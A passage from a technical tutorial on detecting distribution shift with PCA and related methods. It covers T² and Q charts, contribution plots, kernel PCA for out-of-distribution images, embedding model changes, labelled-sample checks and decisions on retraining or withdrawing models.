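| PCA scores, separate tests | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| Original pixels, separate tests | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Untrained autoencoder, separate tests | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Class probabilities, separate tests | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| PCA scores, kernel test | 38% | 55% | – |
| Class probabilities, kernel test | 35% | 50% | – |
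| Untrained autoencoder, kernel test | 43% | 61% | – |

When each dimension was tested separately, the class probabilities did best at every sample size, and PCA did worse than no compression with 10,000 images. PCA did slightly better than the class probabilities with a kernel test, which compares all the dimensions at once.

PCA probably performed poorly largely because of which components were kept. If 32 components hold 80% of the variance in 3,072 pixel values, a retained component has on average 77 times the variance of a single pixel value, and a discarded one has a fifth of a pixel value's variance. Adding independent noise with a tenth of a pixel value's variance then raises the variance of a typical retained score by 0.13% and that of a typical discarded score by about 50%. The study tested only the retained scores. A check that also monitored Q, which covers the discarded components,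 would have been much more likely to detect such noise.

The percentages also depend on which shifts were tested. Even testing the class probabilities detected the weakest noise in only 10% of trials with 10,000 images, though it detected strong noise every time. A different set of shifts could have changed the ranking.

Some of the detected shifts were harmless. In one experiment, the reference set showed 100 objects photographed from angles between 0° and 175°, and the new set showed the same objects from 180° to 355°. The tests found a clear difference, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The tests also found a difference between MNIST's own training and test sets (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰). The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, which is too small a difference to justify retraining a model.

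### Later comparisons

Later results on PCA are mixed. Basterrech, Clemmensen and Rubino (2024), in *A Self-Organizing Clustering System for Unsupervised Distribution Shift Detection*, built a stream that switched between normal and adversarial MNIST digits every 2,000 images. PCA and kernel PCA, a nonlinear version, gave unclear signals. A self-organising map, a small neural network that arranges similar inputs close together on a grid, gave a much clearer one. The set-up did not suit PCA, however. The check used only four components, and the first 30% of the stream, which served as the reference, already contained adversarial images. (The map had the same reference.)

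*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) applied the simple separate tests to simulated data with shifts in the mean and found that detectors trained on examples of such drift did not do significantly better.

Kaleche tested which detectors can detect a change that leaves the mean and covariance exactly the same. To create such a change, Kaleche took windows of 200 text embeddings, made the texts in each window less diverse, and then stretched and moved the points to restore the original mean and covariance. Kaleche measured each detector's success by its AUC, the probability that it gives a changed window a higher value than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

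Across three embedding models, a detector that compares covariance matrices scored 0.54 to 0.66. Distances to nearest neighbours scored 0.91 to 0.98, and a statistic based on the Mahalanobis distance (the square root of T² when every component is kept) scored 0.98 to 1.00. Kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are, scored 1.00 with all three models and took 0.04 milliseconds per window.

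The charts of block averages would have missed this, because the averages of T² and Q over a block depend only on the block's mean and covariance. With little extra computation, an analyst can also chart the average of the squared T² values, using the reference mean and covariance. Kaleche's kurtosis is the same average with the mean and covariance taken from the window itself. For normally distributed scores on k components, the average is k(k + 2), or 99 for nine components.

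Kaleche constructed this change to defeat covariance checks, so it is unclear how often it would occur naturally. Comparing covariances gave an AUC of 1.00 on more realistic changes, such as texts that had become less diverse.

### Single unfamiliar inputs

The detectors so far compare groups of records. A related task, out-of-distribution detection, checks whether a single image is unlike anything in the training data. The obvious PCA method fits components to the embeddings of the training images and flags any image with a large reconstruction error, as a Q chart does. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) reports that this method separates familiar from unfamiliar images poorly, and attributes this to the curved shape of the data.

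Their remedy is kernel PCA, which transforms the data nonlinearly before it fits the components:

1. Take the embedding z that the classifier computes just before its last layer, and divide it by its length.
2. Compute M new values, each of the form cos(ω · z + u). The vectors ω and the offsets u are random numbers, drawn once and then kept.
3. Fit ordinary PCA to these values for the training images, and use a new image's reconstruction error as its score.

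The first step alone corresponds to a cosine kernel, which compares only the directions of embeddings. This may help because reconstruction error grows with an embedding's length, so a familiar image with a long embedding can have a larger error than an unfamiliar image with a short one. The second step approximates a Gaussian kernel, which treats two embeddings as similar only if they are close together.

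Fang and colleagues tested the method on a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs, with four other image collections as the unfamiliar data. They set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. The full method wrongly accepted 49% of unfamiliar images on average, compared with 54% for a search for the nearest training image. Its rate was 9% for close-up textures but 73% for photographs of places. Kernel PCA's main advantage was efficiency. It needed 29 megabytes of storage instead of 20 gigabytes, and took under 0.1 milliseconds per image instead of 16.

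A detector that misses half of the unfamiliar images can still reveal a shift in a block of images. If 10% of the new images become unfamiliar, the share that the detector flags rises from 5% to about 9.6%. In a block of 1,000 independent images, that increase is almost seven standard errors.

The best score depends on the type of network. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on two types of image network. Reconstruction errors from PCA and kernel PCA were among the best scores for vision transformers, the newer type, but other scores did better on convolutional networks. PCA's reconstruction error worked better when components were fitted separately for each class and the error was computed with those of the predicted class. This improved results in all 32 comparisons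 on convolutional networks and in 26 of 32 on transformers. It is the same idea as using a separate reference for each operating state of a plant.

### Kernel PCA on muscle signals

A clear separation on a plot does not guarantee a usable alarm. *Detecting Domain Shifts in Myoelectric Activations* (Sun, Lim and colleagues, 2025) studied electrical signals from arm muscles, which can control a prosthetic hand. These signals differ between people and between sessions with the same person. For most grasps, kernel PCA with a cosine kernel and three components placed two people's signals in separate regions, and did the same for one person's signals from two sessions on the same day.

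Sun and colleagues then joined the recordings into a stream and tried to detect each change of person or session as it occurred. Kernel PCA was too demanding for this, so they used it only for the plots. Most configurations raised false alarms more than 90% of the time. The best configuration measured the trend in each window of muscle activity, calculated its distance from recent trends, and passed that distance to standard drift detectors. Two detectors had F1 scores between 0.31 and 0.41, where 1 means finding every change without a false alarm, and the others scored below 0.06. Versions of PCA that update with the stream did not noticeably improve the results.

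The data were difficult because one person's signals fluctuated more within a session than signals differed from person to person. The plots compared two groups whose boundaries Sun and colleagues already knew, but a detector has to find the boundary among all the other fluctuations.

### When the embedding model changes

Components fitted to one model's embeddings do not apply to another's. The order and direction of an embedding's coordinates are arbitrary results of training, so the 217th number in one model's embeddings is unrelated to the 217th in another's. If the two models' embeddings differ in length, the loadings fitted to one cannot be multiplied with the other.

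If the old and new embeddings have the same length, the calculation still runs, but its results are meaningless. Suppose a new model produced the old 384-number embeddings, randomly rotated about their mean. The distances between texts would stay the same, but the 160 old components, which captured 90% of the variance, would capture only about 42% (160/384). The average of Q would rise almost sixfold even though the texts had not changed.

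Any classifier that takes the embeddings as inputs has the same problem. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained simple classifiers to recognise toxic comments from the embeddings of two language models. They then disturbed the embeddings of the test comments and rescaled them to length 1. With random noise of standard deviation 0.02 in each coordinate, the AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The classifiers' average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8.

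Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment simulates updates rather than measuring a real one. The disturbance was also much larger than the rotation of about 1° they equate it with. Noise of 0.02 in each of 896 coordinates has a total length of 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6, which turns an embedding of length 1 by about 31°. It is also hard to explain why adding the same small vector to every embedding also reduced the AUC to near chance, since this changes every comment's score by almost the same amount and should barely affect the ranking.

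Monitoring average confidence could detect the failure. With two classes, confidence lies between 0.5 and 1, so its average over 1,000 independent comments has a standard error of at most 0.008, and a fall of 0.12 is at least 15 standard errors. Q would also rise. If the 200 components retained from the 896 hold 90% of the variance, noise of this size would raise the average Q to nearly three times its usual value, or higher.

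When the embedding model changes, the safest approach is to start a new check. The analyst embeds the original reference texts or images with the new model, then refits the means, components and limits. This is possible only if the analyst has kept the originals and not just their embeddings. Running recent data through both models for a while shows whether an alarm was already active before the change. Sahoo and colleagues also recommend retraining the safety classifier at every update.

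An outside provider may change a model without notice. To detect this, the analyst can embed the same hundred texts every day and compare the results with stored copies. Since the texts stay the same, any difference beyond rounding means that the model has changed. It is harder to judge how much a small change matters. *The Geometric Canary* (2026) slightly altered models' weights and compared the embeddings before and after. One of the smallest alterations moved accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, but the distance left after Procrustes alignment was 37 times as large as a measure based on the ranking of distances between inputs. Alignment can therefore raise an alarm over changes that have no practical effect.

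### The main alternatives

The simplest alternative for a classifier is to monitor its own outputs. The analyst compares the distribution of each class probability in the new data with its distribution in held-out reference data, using a separate test for each class, as with PCA scores. This needs no extra model and gives most weight to the differences that affect predictions, which is probably why it did best in the study by Rabanser and colleagues. But very different inputs can produce the same outputs. A digit classifier, for example, will assign a photograph of a cat to one of the ten digits, possibly with high confidence. There is even less to monitor in a regression model, because it has only one output.

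Another method is to train a second classifier to tell old records from new ones. The analyst trains it on half of the data and tests it on the other half. If nothing has changed, it should be right about half the time, so 59 or more correct answers out of 100 is evidence of a shift at the 5% level. The method can detect almost any kind of difference, and the records the classifier most confidently labels as new show what the shift looks like. However, it needs plenty of data, and it detected only 21% of shifts with 100 new images. With autocorrelated data, the two halves must be separate stretches of time, as when the analyst splits the reference data.

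Kernel two-sample tests compare whole distributions without training anything. The usual statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, starts from a similarity between two records such as exp(−r²/2s²), where r is the distance between them and s is a chosen bandwidth. It adds the average similarity among old records to that among new records and subtracts twice the average similarity between old and new. The result is close to zero if the distributions are the same, and shuffling the labels "old" and "new" many times shows how large it can get by chance. (For time series, the analyst should shuffle whole blocks.)

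The test's performance depends heavily on the bandwidth. On Kaleche's covariance-preserving change, the common choice of the median distance between records gave an AUC of 0.60, and a quarter of that distance gave 1.00. With a suitable bandwidth, the test also detected changes that Kaleche had optimised to evade covariance, kurtosis and nearest-neighbour checks. Computation time grows with the square of the number of records, so Rabanser and colleagues stopped at 1,000. Approximating the test with random cosines, like those in kernel PCA, reduces this time. In *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026), a version with 500 cosines reached the same decisions as the exact test in three scenarios with simulated 768-number embeddings.

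### When PCA is still the better choice

Few detectors do better than PCA on correlated sensor readings and similar tabular data, where the loadings can be interpreted and a broken correlation directly raises Q. PCA can also score a single record as soon as it arrives, whereas the old-versus-new classifier and the kernel test need a batch. It suits regression models, and it can reveal a change in the inputs before the model's outputs change.

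For images and text, a classifier's outputs are usually the better first check, and PCA on embeddings is a useful second one. PCA can detect changes that don't show up in the outputs, and it requires storing only the means, loadings and limits, not the reference records. Its scores can also serve as input to another detection method. In the study by Rabanser and colleagues, the kernel test detected 38% of shifts from 100 images using 32 PCA scores and 28% using the original pixels.

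## Finding the cause and deciding what to do about the model

An alarm on T², Q or a block average means the inputs differ from the reference data. It does not show which input is responsible or whether the model's predictions have become worse. It makes sense to look for the cause first, because if a sensor has failed, a technician can repair it without changing the model.

### Contribution plots

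A contribution plot is a bar chart showing how much each original variable contributes to an alarm statistic. For Q, variable j contributes its squared reconstruction error, (zⱼ − ẑⱼ)². The usual rule, described in *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis* (2022), assigns the fault to the variable with the largest contribution.

One way to divide T² is to give variable j the amount

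zⱼ × (t₁vⱼ₁/λ₁ + t₂vⱼ₂/λ₂ + … + t_k vⱼ_k/λ_k),

where vⱼ₁ is its loading on the first component. These amounts add up to T², but some can be negative. If the two thermometers from the earlier example both read 2, each contributes 2.1 to a T² of 4.2. If they read 3 and −0.5, they contribute 2.0 and −0.3, because the second reading pulls the score back towards its mean.

MacGregor and Kourti show such a plot for the first record after fouling began in the second section of their simulated polyethylene reactor. The largest contributions to Q came from the temperature of the mixture leaving that section and the temperature of the coolant entering its jacket. Both instruments were working. An engineer who sees these two temperatures together would suspect poor heat transfer, and therefore fouling. MacGregor and Kourti warn that the plot greatly narrows the search but does not establish the cause.

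Some variables contribute more than others even on normal days, so it helps to divide each contribution by its average in the reference data. When a block average triggers the alarm, the analyst should average each variable's residuals over the block before squaring them.

### Why healthy sensors can look faulty

PCA reconstructs each variable from all the variables, including any faulty one. A false reading therefore also changes the reconstructions of the healthy sensors and raises their contributions, an effect engineers call smearing.

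With only two thermometers, the plot can't show which one is wrong. PCA reconstructs each reading as the average of the two, so smearing always makes their contributions equal.

A third thermometer helps if only one is faulty. Suppose all three are equally correlated and the check keeps one component, so that each reconstruction is the average of the three readings. If the first thermometer reads 3 and the others read 0, the average is 1 and the residuals are 2, −1 and −1. The contributions are 4, 1 and 1, and the largest belongs to the faulty thermometer. But if a shared fault makes the first two read 3 while the third reads 0, the average is 2 and the contributions are 1, 1 and 4, so the largest belongs to the only healthy thermometer. *Large Multistream Data Analytics for Monitoring and Diagnostics in Manufacturing Systems* (2018) notes that contribution plots do not guarantee a correct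 answer when several sensors are faulty.

Even when only one sensor is faulty, the largest contribution to Q can come from a sensor that is working. For example, a pipe might split into two branches, with a flow meter on the main pipe and one on each branch. If the branch flows vary independently and by equal amounts, the standardised total is close to (z₂ + z₃)/√2, where z₂ and z₃ are the standardised branch flows. One component has almost no variance, with loadings of 0.71, −0.5 and −0.5, and the check keeps the other two. Every residual is then a multiple of those loadings, so the main meter always accounts for 50% of Q and each branch meter for 25%, whichever meter is wrong. Someone who follows the usual rule of blaming the largest contributor will therefore replace the main meter even when a branch meter is faulty.

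Reconstruction-based contributions reduce the problem. For each variable, the analyst calculates how far Q would fall after the best possible correction to that variable alone:

1. Let rⱼ be the variable's residual, and let cⱼ be the fraction of an error in that variable that remains in its own residual. For the three thermometers, cⱼ is 2/3.
2. Subtracting f from the variable changes Q to Q − 2frⱼ + f²cⱼ.
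3. This is smallest when f = rⱼ/cⱼ, and Q then falls by rⱼ²/cⱼ.

When one faulty thermometer reads 3, correcting it lowers Q from 6 to 0, while correcting either of the others lowers Q by only 1.5. In the pipe example, all three meters get the same value, which is correct because changing any one of them would make the flows balance again.

With this method, if one sensor is faulty and its error is large compared with the noise, no other variable can have a higher value than the faulty one. *Root-KGD* (2024) describes the method as better than the ordinary plot at suppressing smearing, but some smearing remains. *Structured Sparsity Modeling for Improved Multivariate Statistical Analysis based Fault Isolation* (2020) reports a test with one biased sensor in which the method identified the right variable but also gave high values to four others. *ABIGX* (2023) says that such methods treat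 each variable separately, which could be a significant problem for nonlinear models.

When several variables have similar values, the analyst needs evidence from outside the PCA. A technician can compare the suspect instrument with a portable one, and the maintenance log may show that someone replaced or recalibrated it on the day the change began.

### Aged sensors or different gases

Even if the plot identifies the right variables, their readings may have changed for a harmless reason. A public data set illustrates this difficulty with 13,910 recordings from 16 chemical sensors, which researchers exposed to six gases at various concentrations. Each recording has 128 features, eight per sensor, and the recordings come in ten batches in time order. The sensors aged and their surfaces became contaminated, so the same gas no longer produced the same response.

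The mix of gases also changed, and toluene is missing from batches 4 and 5. Suppose toluene recordings average 3 on some component, the other five gases average −0.6, and all six are equally common in the reference data. The overall average is then 0. Without toluene, it falls to −0.6, even though every sensor responds as before.

Hao and Chan (2026), in *Anytime-valid goodness-of-fit test by e-spacings*, separate the two explanations by removing the effect of the gas and its concentration from the scores:

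1. Divide the recordings in batches 1 to 3 at random into a half for fitting and two quarters, one for comparison and one as a control.
2. Fit PCA to the first half and compute eight scores for every recording.
3. For each gas, fit a curve that predicts each score from the logarithm of the concentration (plus one) and its square.
4. Divide each prediction error by its usual size for that gas, and ignore the sign.
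5. Draw up to three recordings of each gas from each of batches 4 to 10, which gives 120 in all. Pair each one with a comparison recording of the same gas.
6. Go through the pairs in batch order and test whether the newer recording has the larger error more or less than half of the time.

The test updates a measure of evidence after every pair and raises an alarm when the measure reaches 20. This limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5%, however often the analyst checks the results. The repeated weekly tests described earlier don't guarantee this limit.

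Hao and Chan applied the test to the average error over the eight components and to each component separately. They compared the test with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test adjusted for repeated use, then repeated the analysis 1,000 times with new random draws.

| Test | First alarm in the main analysis | Repeats with an alarm | Average position of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error over eight components | Record 17 | 91.4% | 69 |
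| Eight separate tests, combined | Record 17 | 94.0% | 65 |
| Adjusted Kolmogorov-Smirnov test | Record 88 | 76% | 98 |

The last column counts a repeat without an alarm as 120. The alarm at record 17 fell in batch 5, which was lucky, since the average position across the repeats corresponds to batch 7 or 8. None of the tests raised an alarm on the control recordings in the main analysis.

Most of the evidence for the change came from components 6 and 7, so an analyst who plotted only the first two scores could easily have missed it. To find the sensors involved, the analyst could add up the contributions of each sensor's eight features to components 6 and 7.

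The result is good evidence that the sensors' responses changed, but other causes are possible. The pairs match on gas but not on concentration. If the later batches contained concentrations that were rare in the first three, the fitted curves might be less accurate at those concentrations, and the errors would grow even if the sensors had not changed. A change in an unrecorded condition, such as humidity, could also look like ageing.

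The test also requires knowing the gas and its concentration, which would be unknown in normal use of a deployed gas classifier, so it suits periodic checks with known gases. In a plant, the same approach works with any condition that someone records independently of the suspect sensors, such as the product grade.

### Components that resist drift

Seiter, Fries and colleagues (2026), in *Anchor PCA*, used the same recordings to look for components that stay useful as the sensors age. Ordinary PCA can select a direction that varies greatly in only one or two batches. Anchor PCA favours directions that matter in all of them:

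1. Fit PCA to each early batch separately and keep k components.
2. For each batch, form the matrix that turns a centred record into its reconstruction, and average these matrices. A direction that lies within the retained components of every batch gets the value 1 in the average, and a direction that lies outside them in some batches gets less.
3. Add a multiple of this average to the average covariance matrix of the batches, and take the k leading eigenvectors of the sum.

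A larger multiple gives more weight to agreement between batches and less to variance. Seiter and colleagues chose the multiple by leaving out one early batch at a time and measuring how much of that batch's variance the components explained. The table shows the results with 20 components fitted to batches 1 to 6. The last column gives the accuracy of a linear classifier that identifies the gas from the 20 scores.

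| Method | Variance explained, batches 1–6 | Variance explained, batches 7–10 | Accuracy on later batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PCA | 98.1% | 75.5% | 68.6% |
| Anchor PCA | 93.4% | 87.1% | 74.6% |
| Anchor PCA, agreement first | 92.8% | 87.3% | 75.6% |

With ordinary PCA, the unexplained share of the variance rose almost thirteenfold, from 1.9% to 24.5%. With Anchor PCA, it only roughly doubled, from 6.6% to 12.9%. Ordinary PCA is therefore probably the better choice for an alarm, and Anchor PCA for producing the inputs of a model that has to keep working. Anchor PCA explained more of the later variance than ordinary PCA in 14 of 18 combinations of batches and numbers of components.

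These percentages measure variation around each batch's own mean, so they leave out any movement of the mean. They also aren't adjusted for the mix of gases, which may explain part of the fall.

### Whether the model is worse

A large change in the inputs can be harmless. The image classifier described earlier, for example, remained accurate on photographs from new angles. A concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged is more dangerous. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) simulated such a shift and tested whether standard monitors would detect it.

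Lafrance and colleagues started from a survey on mental health in technology companies. A model based on decision trees used 22 answers to predict whether a person had sought treatment. Its most important input was how much the person's mental health interfered with work. The researchers estimated equations that describe how each answer depends on others, and used them to generate artificial respondents. They then weakened the effect of interference on seeking treatment in 20 equal steps, down to half its original strength. This change represents people who still struggle at work but increasingly try to help themselves.

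The PCA monitor kept five components, and its alarm limit was three standard deviations above the average reconstruction error. The table shows every fifth step, each with 500 artificial respondents. Precision is the share of people predicted to have sought treatment who had actually done so.

| Step | Reduction of the effect | Precision | Accuracy | PCA reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
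| 0 | 0% | 0.783 | 0.789 | 0.205 |
| 5 | 12.5% | 0.734 | 0.776 | 0.208 |
| 10 | 25% | 0.707 | 0.771 | 0.209 |
| 15 | 37.5% | 0.656 | 0.724 | 0.207 |
| 20 | 50% | 0.688 | 0.702 | 0.207 |

The reconstruction error never triggered an alert. A monitor that compared each input separately triggered alerts at 14 of the 21 points, but these were noise. With 22 inputs, at least one often differed from the reference by chance, and the alerts began when precision had hardly changed.

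PCA could not have detected this change, because the simulation altered only the outcomes. The experiment still shows how much accuracy a model can lose while every input monitor works correctly. It also suggests a test to run before deployment. Lafrance and colleagues weakened the effects of the five most important inputs one at a time, by up to half, and only weakening the effect of work interference pushed precision below 0.7 for three steps in a row. Anyone running this model would know to keep checking whether the relation between work interference and the outcome still holds.

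### Checking a labelled sample

The analyst can directly check whether the model is worse only by obtaining some true outcomes. A small sample can reveal a large drop in accuracy. Suppose a classifier used to be right 90% of the time, and the analyst obtains labels for 100 new records and decides to act if 84 or fewer predictions are correct. The analyst will act 4% of the time if accuracy is unchanged, and 87% of the time if it has fallen to 80%. Smaller drops require many more labels, and detecting a fall from 90% to 87% about as reliably takes roughly 950.

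For a soft sensor, the analyst compares the estimates with laboratory results. If the errors normally have a standard deviation of 1 unit, the average of 16 independent errors has a standard error of 0.25, so a constant offset of 1 unit is easy to see. At one sample per eight-hour shift, collecting 16 samples takes a little over five days, so it may be worth paying for extra samples during an investigation.

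The records should be a random sample if the analyst wants to estimate overall accuracy. Labeling extra records that exceed the T² or Q limit is also useful, because the model may be least accurate on them. The analyst then has to weight each group's accuracy by its share of all records. Suppose 10% of all records exceed a limit, and the analyst labels 50 of these and 50 others. If the model is correct on 30 of the first group and 45 of the second, its accuracies are 60% and 90%, and the overall estimate is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 90% = 87%. The plain average, 75%, would be far too low.

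Comparing the groups also helps identify the type of shift. If accuracy has fallen even among records that look normal on both charts, the relation between inputs and outcome has probably changed. If it has fallen only among flagged records, the more likely cause is false readings or inputs outside the range of the training data.

Outcomes that arrive on their own are rarely a random sample. A bank learns of an early loan default within months, but it can't confirm that a loan was good until much later, so the first outcomes to arrive will make the loans look worse than they are.

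Delay can also make labels useless for quick detection. In their simulation, Lafrance and colleagues assumed 300 records a day, so the 20 steps lasted about a month. A detector that raised an alarm when precision fell more than 0.05 below its starting value first did so at step 6 if labels arrived immediately, and at step 10 if they arrived a week late. If they arrived a month late, it raised no alarm before the simulation ended. The threshold was also rather sensitive. Each precision value was calculated from fewer than 300 positive predictions, so even if nothing had changed, the later of two values would be more than 0.05 lower about 8% of the time.

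### Choosing a response

If the labelled sample shows no loss in performance, the model can stay as it is. The analyst may want to add the new conditions to the reference data so that the alarm does not stay on and hide the next problem.

Repairing a sensor requires evidence, ideally from an independent measurement, that the sensor is faulty and the process has not changed. If the sensor is faulty, retraining the model would be a mistake, because the new model would learn to compensate for the false readings and would give wrong predictions once the sensor was fixed.

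Until the sensor is repaired, the analyst can correct its reading by subtracting rⱼ/cⱼ, the best correction from the reconstruction-based method. For the faulty thermometer among three, this is 2 ÷ (2/3) = 3, which equals the error. The correction works well only if the other sensors predict the reading closely. The analyst can also run the model on both the original and the corrected records to estimate, before any labels arrive, how far the fault moves the predictions.

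Correcting the model's output is reasonable when recent outcomes show a steady error. Suppose ten laboratory results average 2 units below a soft sensor's estimates, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1. The average offset has a standard error of about 0.3, and subtracting 2 from each estimate removes most of the error. This correction might have worked for the gas turbine models of Kaya and colleagues, because their predictions still rose and fell with the measured NOx after the error had grown. If a faulty instrument causes the offset, the correction has to end when someone repairs the instrument.

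Zong and colleagues automate this kind of correction. At the start of each operating period, a language model uses shift logs and maintenance records to identify which of five problems is likely: a fixed offset, a scaling error, a hidden change in load, a change in response speed, or a changed relation between the soft sensor's internal state and its output. The system combines this diagnosis with process signals and laboratory results as they arrive, then applies a limited correction to the output. When the evidence is weak, it returns to the original estimate. In tests on a thickener and a simulated penicillin fermentation, the system reduced the average error by more than 20% for the larger shifts.

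The method leaves the soft sensor unchanged, which is useful because changing its parameters would invalidate its certification. But it needs usable written records and assumes that the main operating condition doesn't change often within a period.

Retraining requires more evidence than a drop in accuracy. The new conditions should be likely to last, and there should be enough labelled records from them. The retrained model should also do better than the old one on records later than any it was trained on. The comparison is fairest when both models are tested on the same records. Suppose the models disagree on 40 of 500 test records, with the new one right on 28 and the old one right on 12. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. After retraining, the analyst should refit the PCA to the new training data and set new limits.

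Whether to withdraw a model depends on what people would use instead. An operator without a soft sensor would probably rely on the last laboratory result. If that result, though hours old, is now more accurate than the soft sensor's estimate, the plant is better off without the sensor. It may be enough to withdraw the model for only some cases. In the example with accuracies of 60% and 90%, people could decide the flagged 10% of cases themselves and leave the rest to the model.

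A model is easier to withdraw if someone has set its minimum performance in advance. Lafrance and colleagues chose a precision of 0.7, 40% better than the 0.5 that guessing would achieve. In 50 repeats of the simulation, precision fell below this level when the effect of work interference had weakened by an average of 33%, with most results between 21% and 44%. If mistakes are dangerous and outcomes take months to arrive, it may be right to withdraw the model before anyone can prove it has failed.

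### Reference data that update automatically

Some processes change slowly even when nothing is wrong, as when a catalyst ages, and a check with fixed components eventually raises an alarm on every record. Moving-window PCA avoids this by refitting the means, standard deviations, components and limits to the most recent records, such as the last 30 days. Recursive PCA updates them after each new record. A simple version estimates the mean and covariance matrix with exponentially weighted moving averages, which give the newest record a small weight, and recalculates the components from the covariance matrix.

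Both methods can hide a slow drift that the check should reveal, because the means, correlations and limits adapt to it. Suppose the correlation between the two thermometers slowly falls from 0.9 to 0.5 while their variances stay the same. With a fixed reference, the 99% limit for Q stays at 0.66, and the share of records above it rises from 1% to 25%. With a moving window, the limit rises to 3.3, and the share returns to about 1%. If one thermometer reads above its mean and the other equally far below, each now has to be 1.29 standard deviations away to raise an alarm, up from 0.58.

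A common precaution is to update the reference only with records that raise no alarm. This prevents most of the damage from a sudden large fault, but it does little against slow drift, because each record is still within the limits when it arrives. It can also block a necessary update. If a lasting but harmless change puts every record over the limit, no new record enters the reference and the alarm stays on.

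An updated reference can also lose earlier normal states. With hourly data and w = 0.001, records more than six months old have a combined weight of about 1%. If a plant makes one product in winter and another in summer, the first normal day of the next winter may look like a fault.

*Monitoring multimode processes* adapts a technique that helps neural networks keep an old skill while they learn a new one. When the plant enters a new operating mode, the method fits loadings that reconstruct the new data well, with a penalty for moving them away from the old loadings. The penalty is largest for changes that would do the most harm in the earlier mode. The method does not need the old records, but the modes must resemble each other. If they do not, keeping a separate reference for each mode is safer.

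An analyst who uses an updated reference should also run a fixed one, and replace the fixed one only after a labelled sample confirms that the model still works under the new conditions. Between replacements, it is worth calculating how much of the variance in the latest data the original components explain. In the gas-sensor data, that share fell from 98.1% to 75.5%. Refitting the components to each new batch might have hidden this drop.
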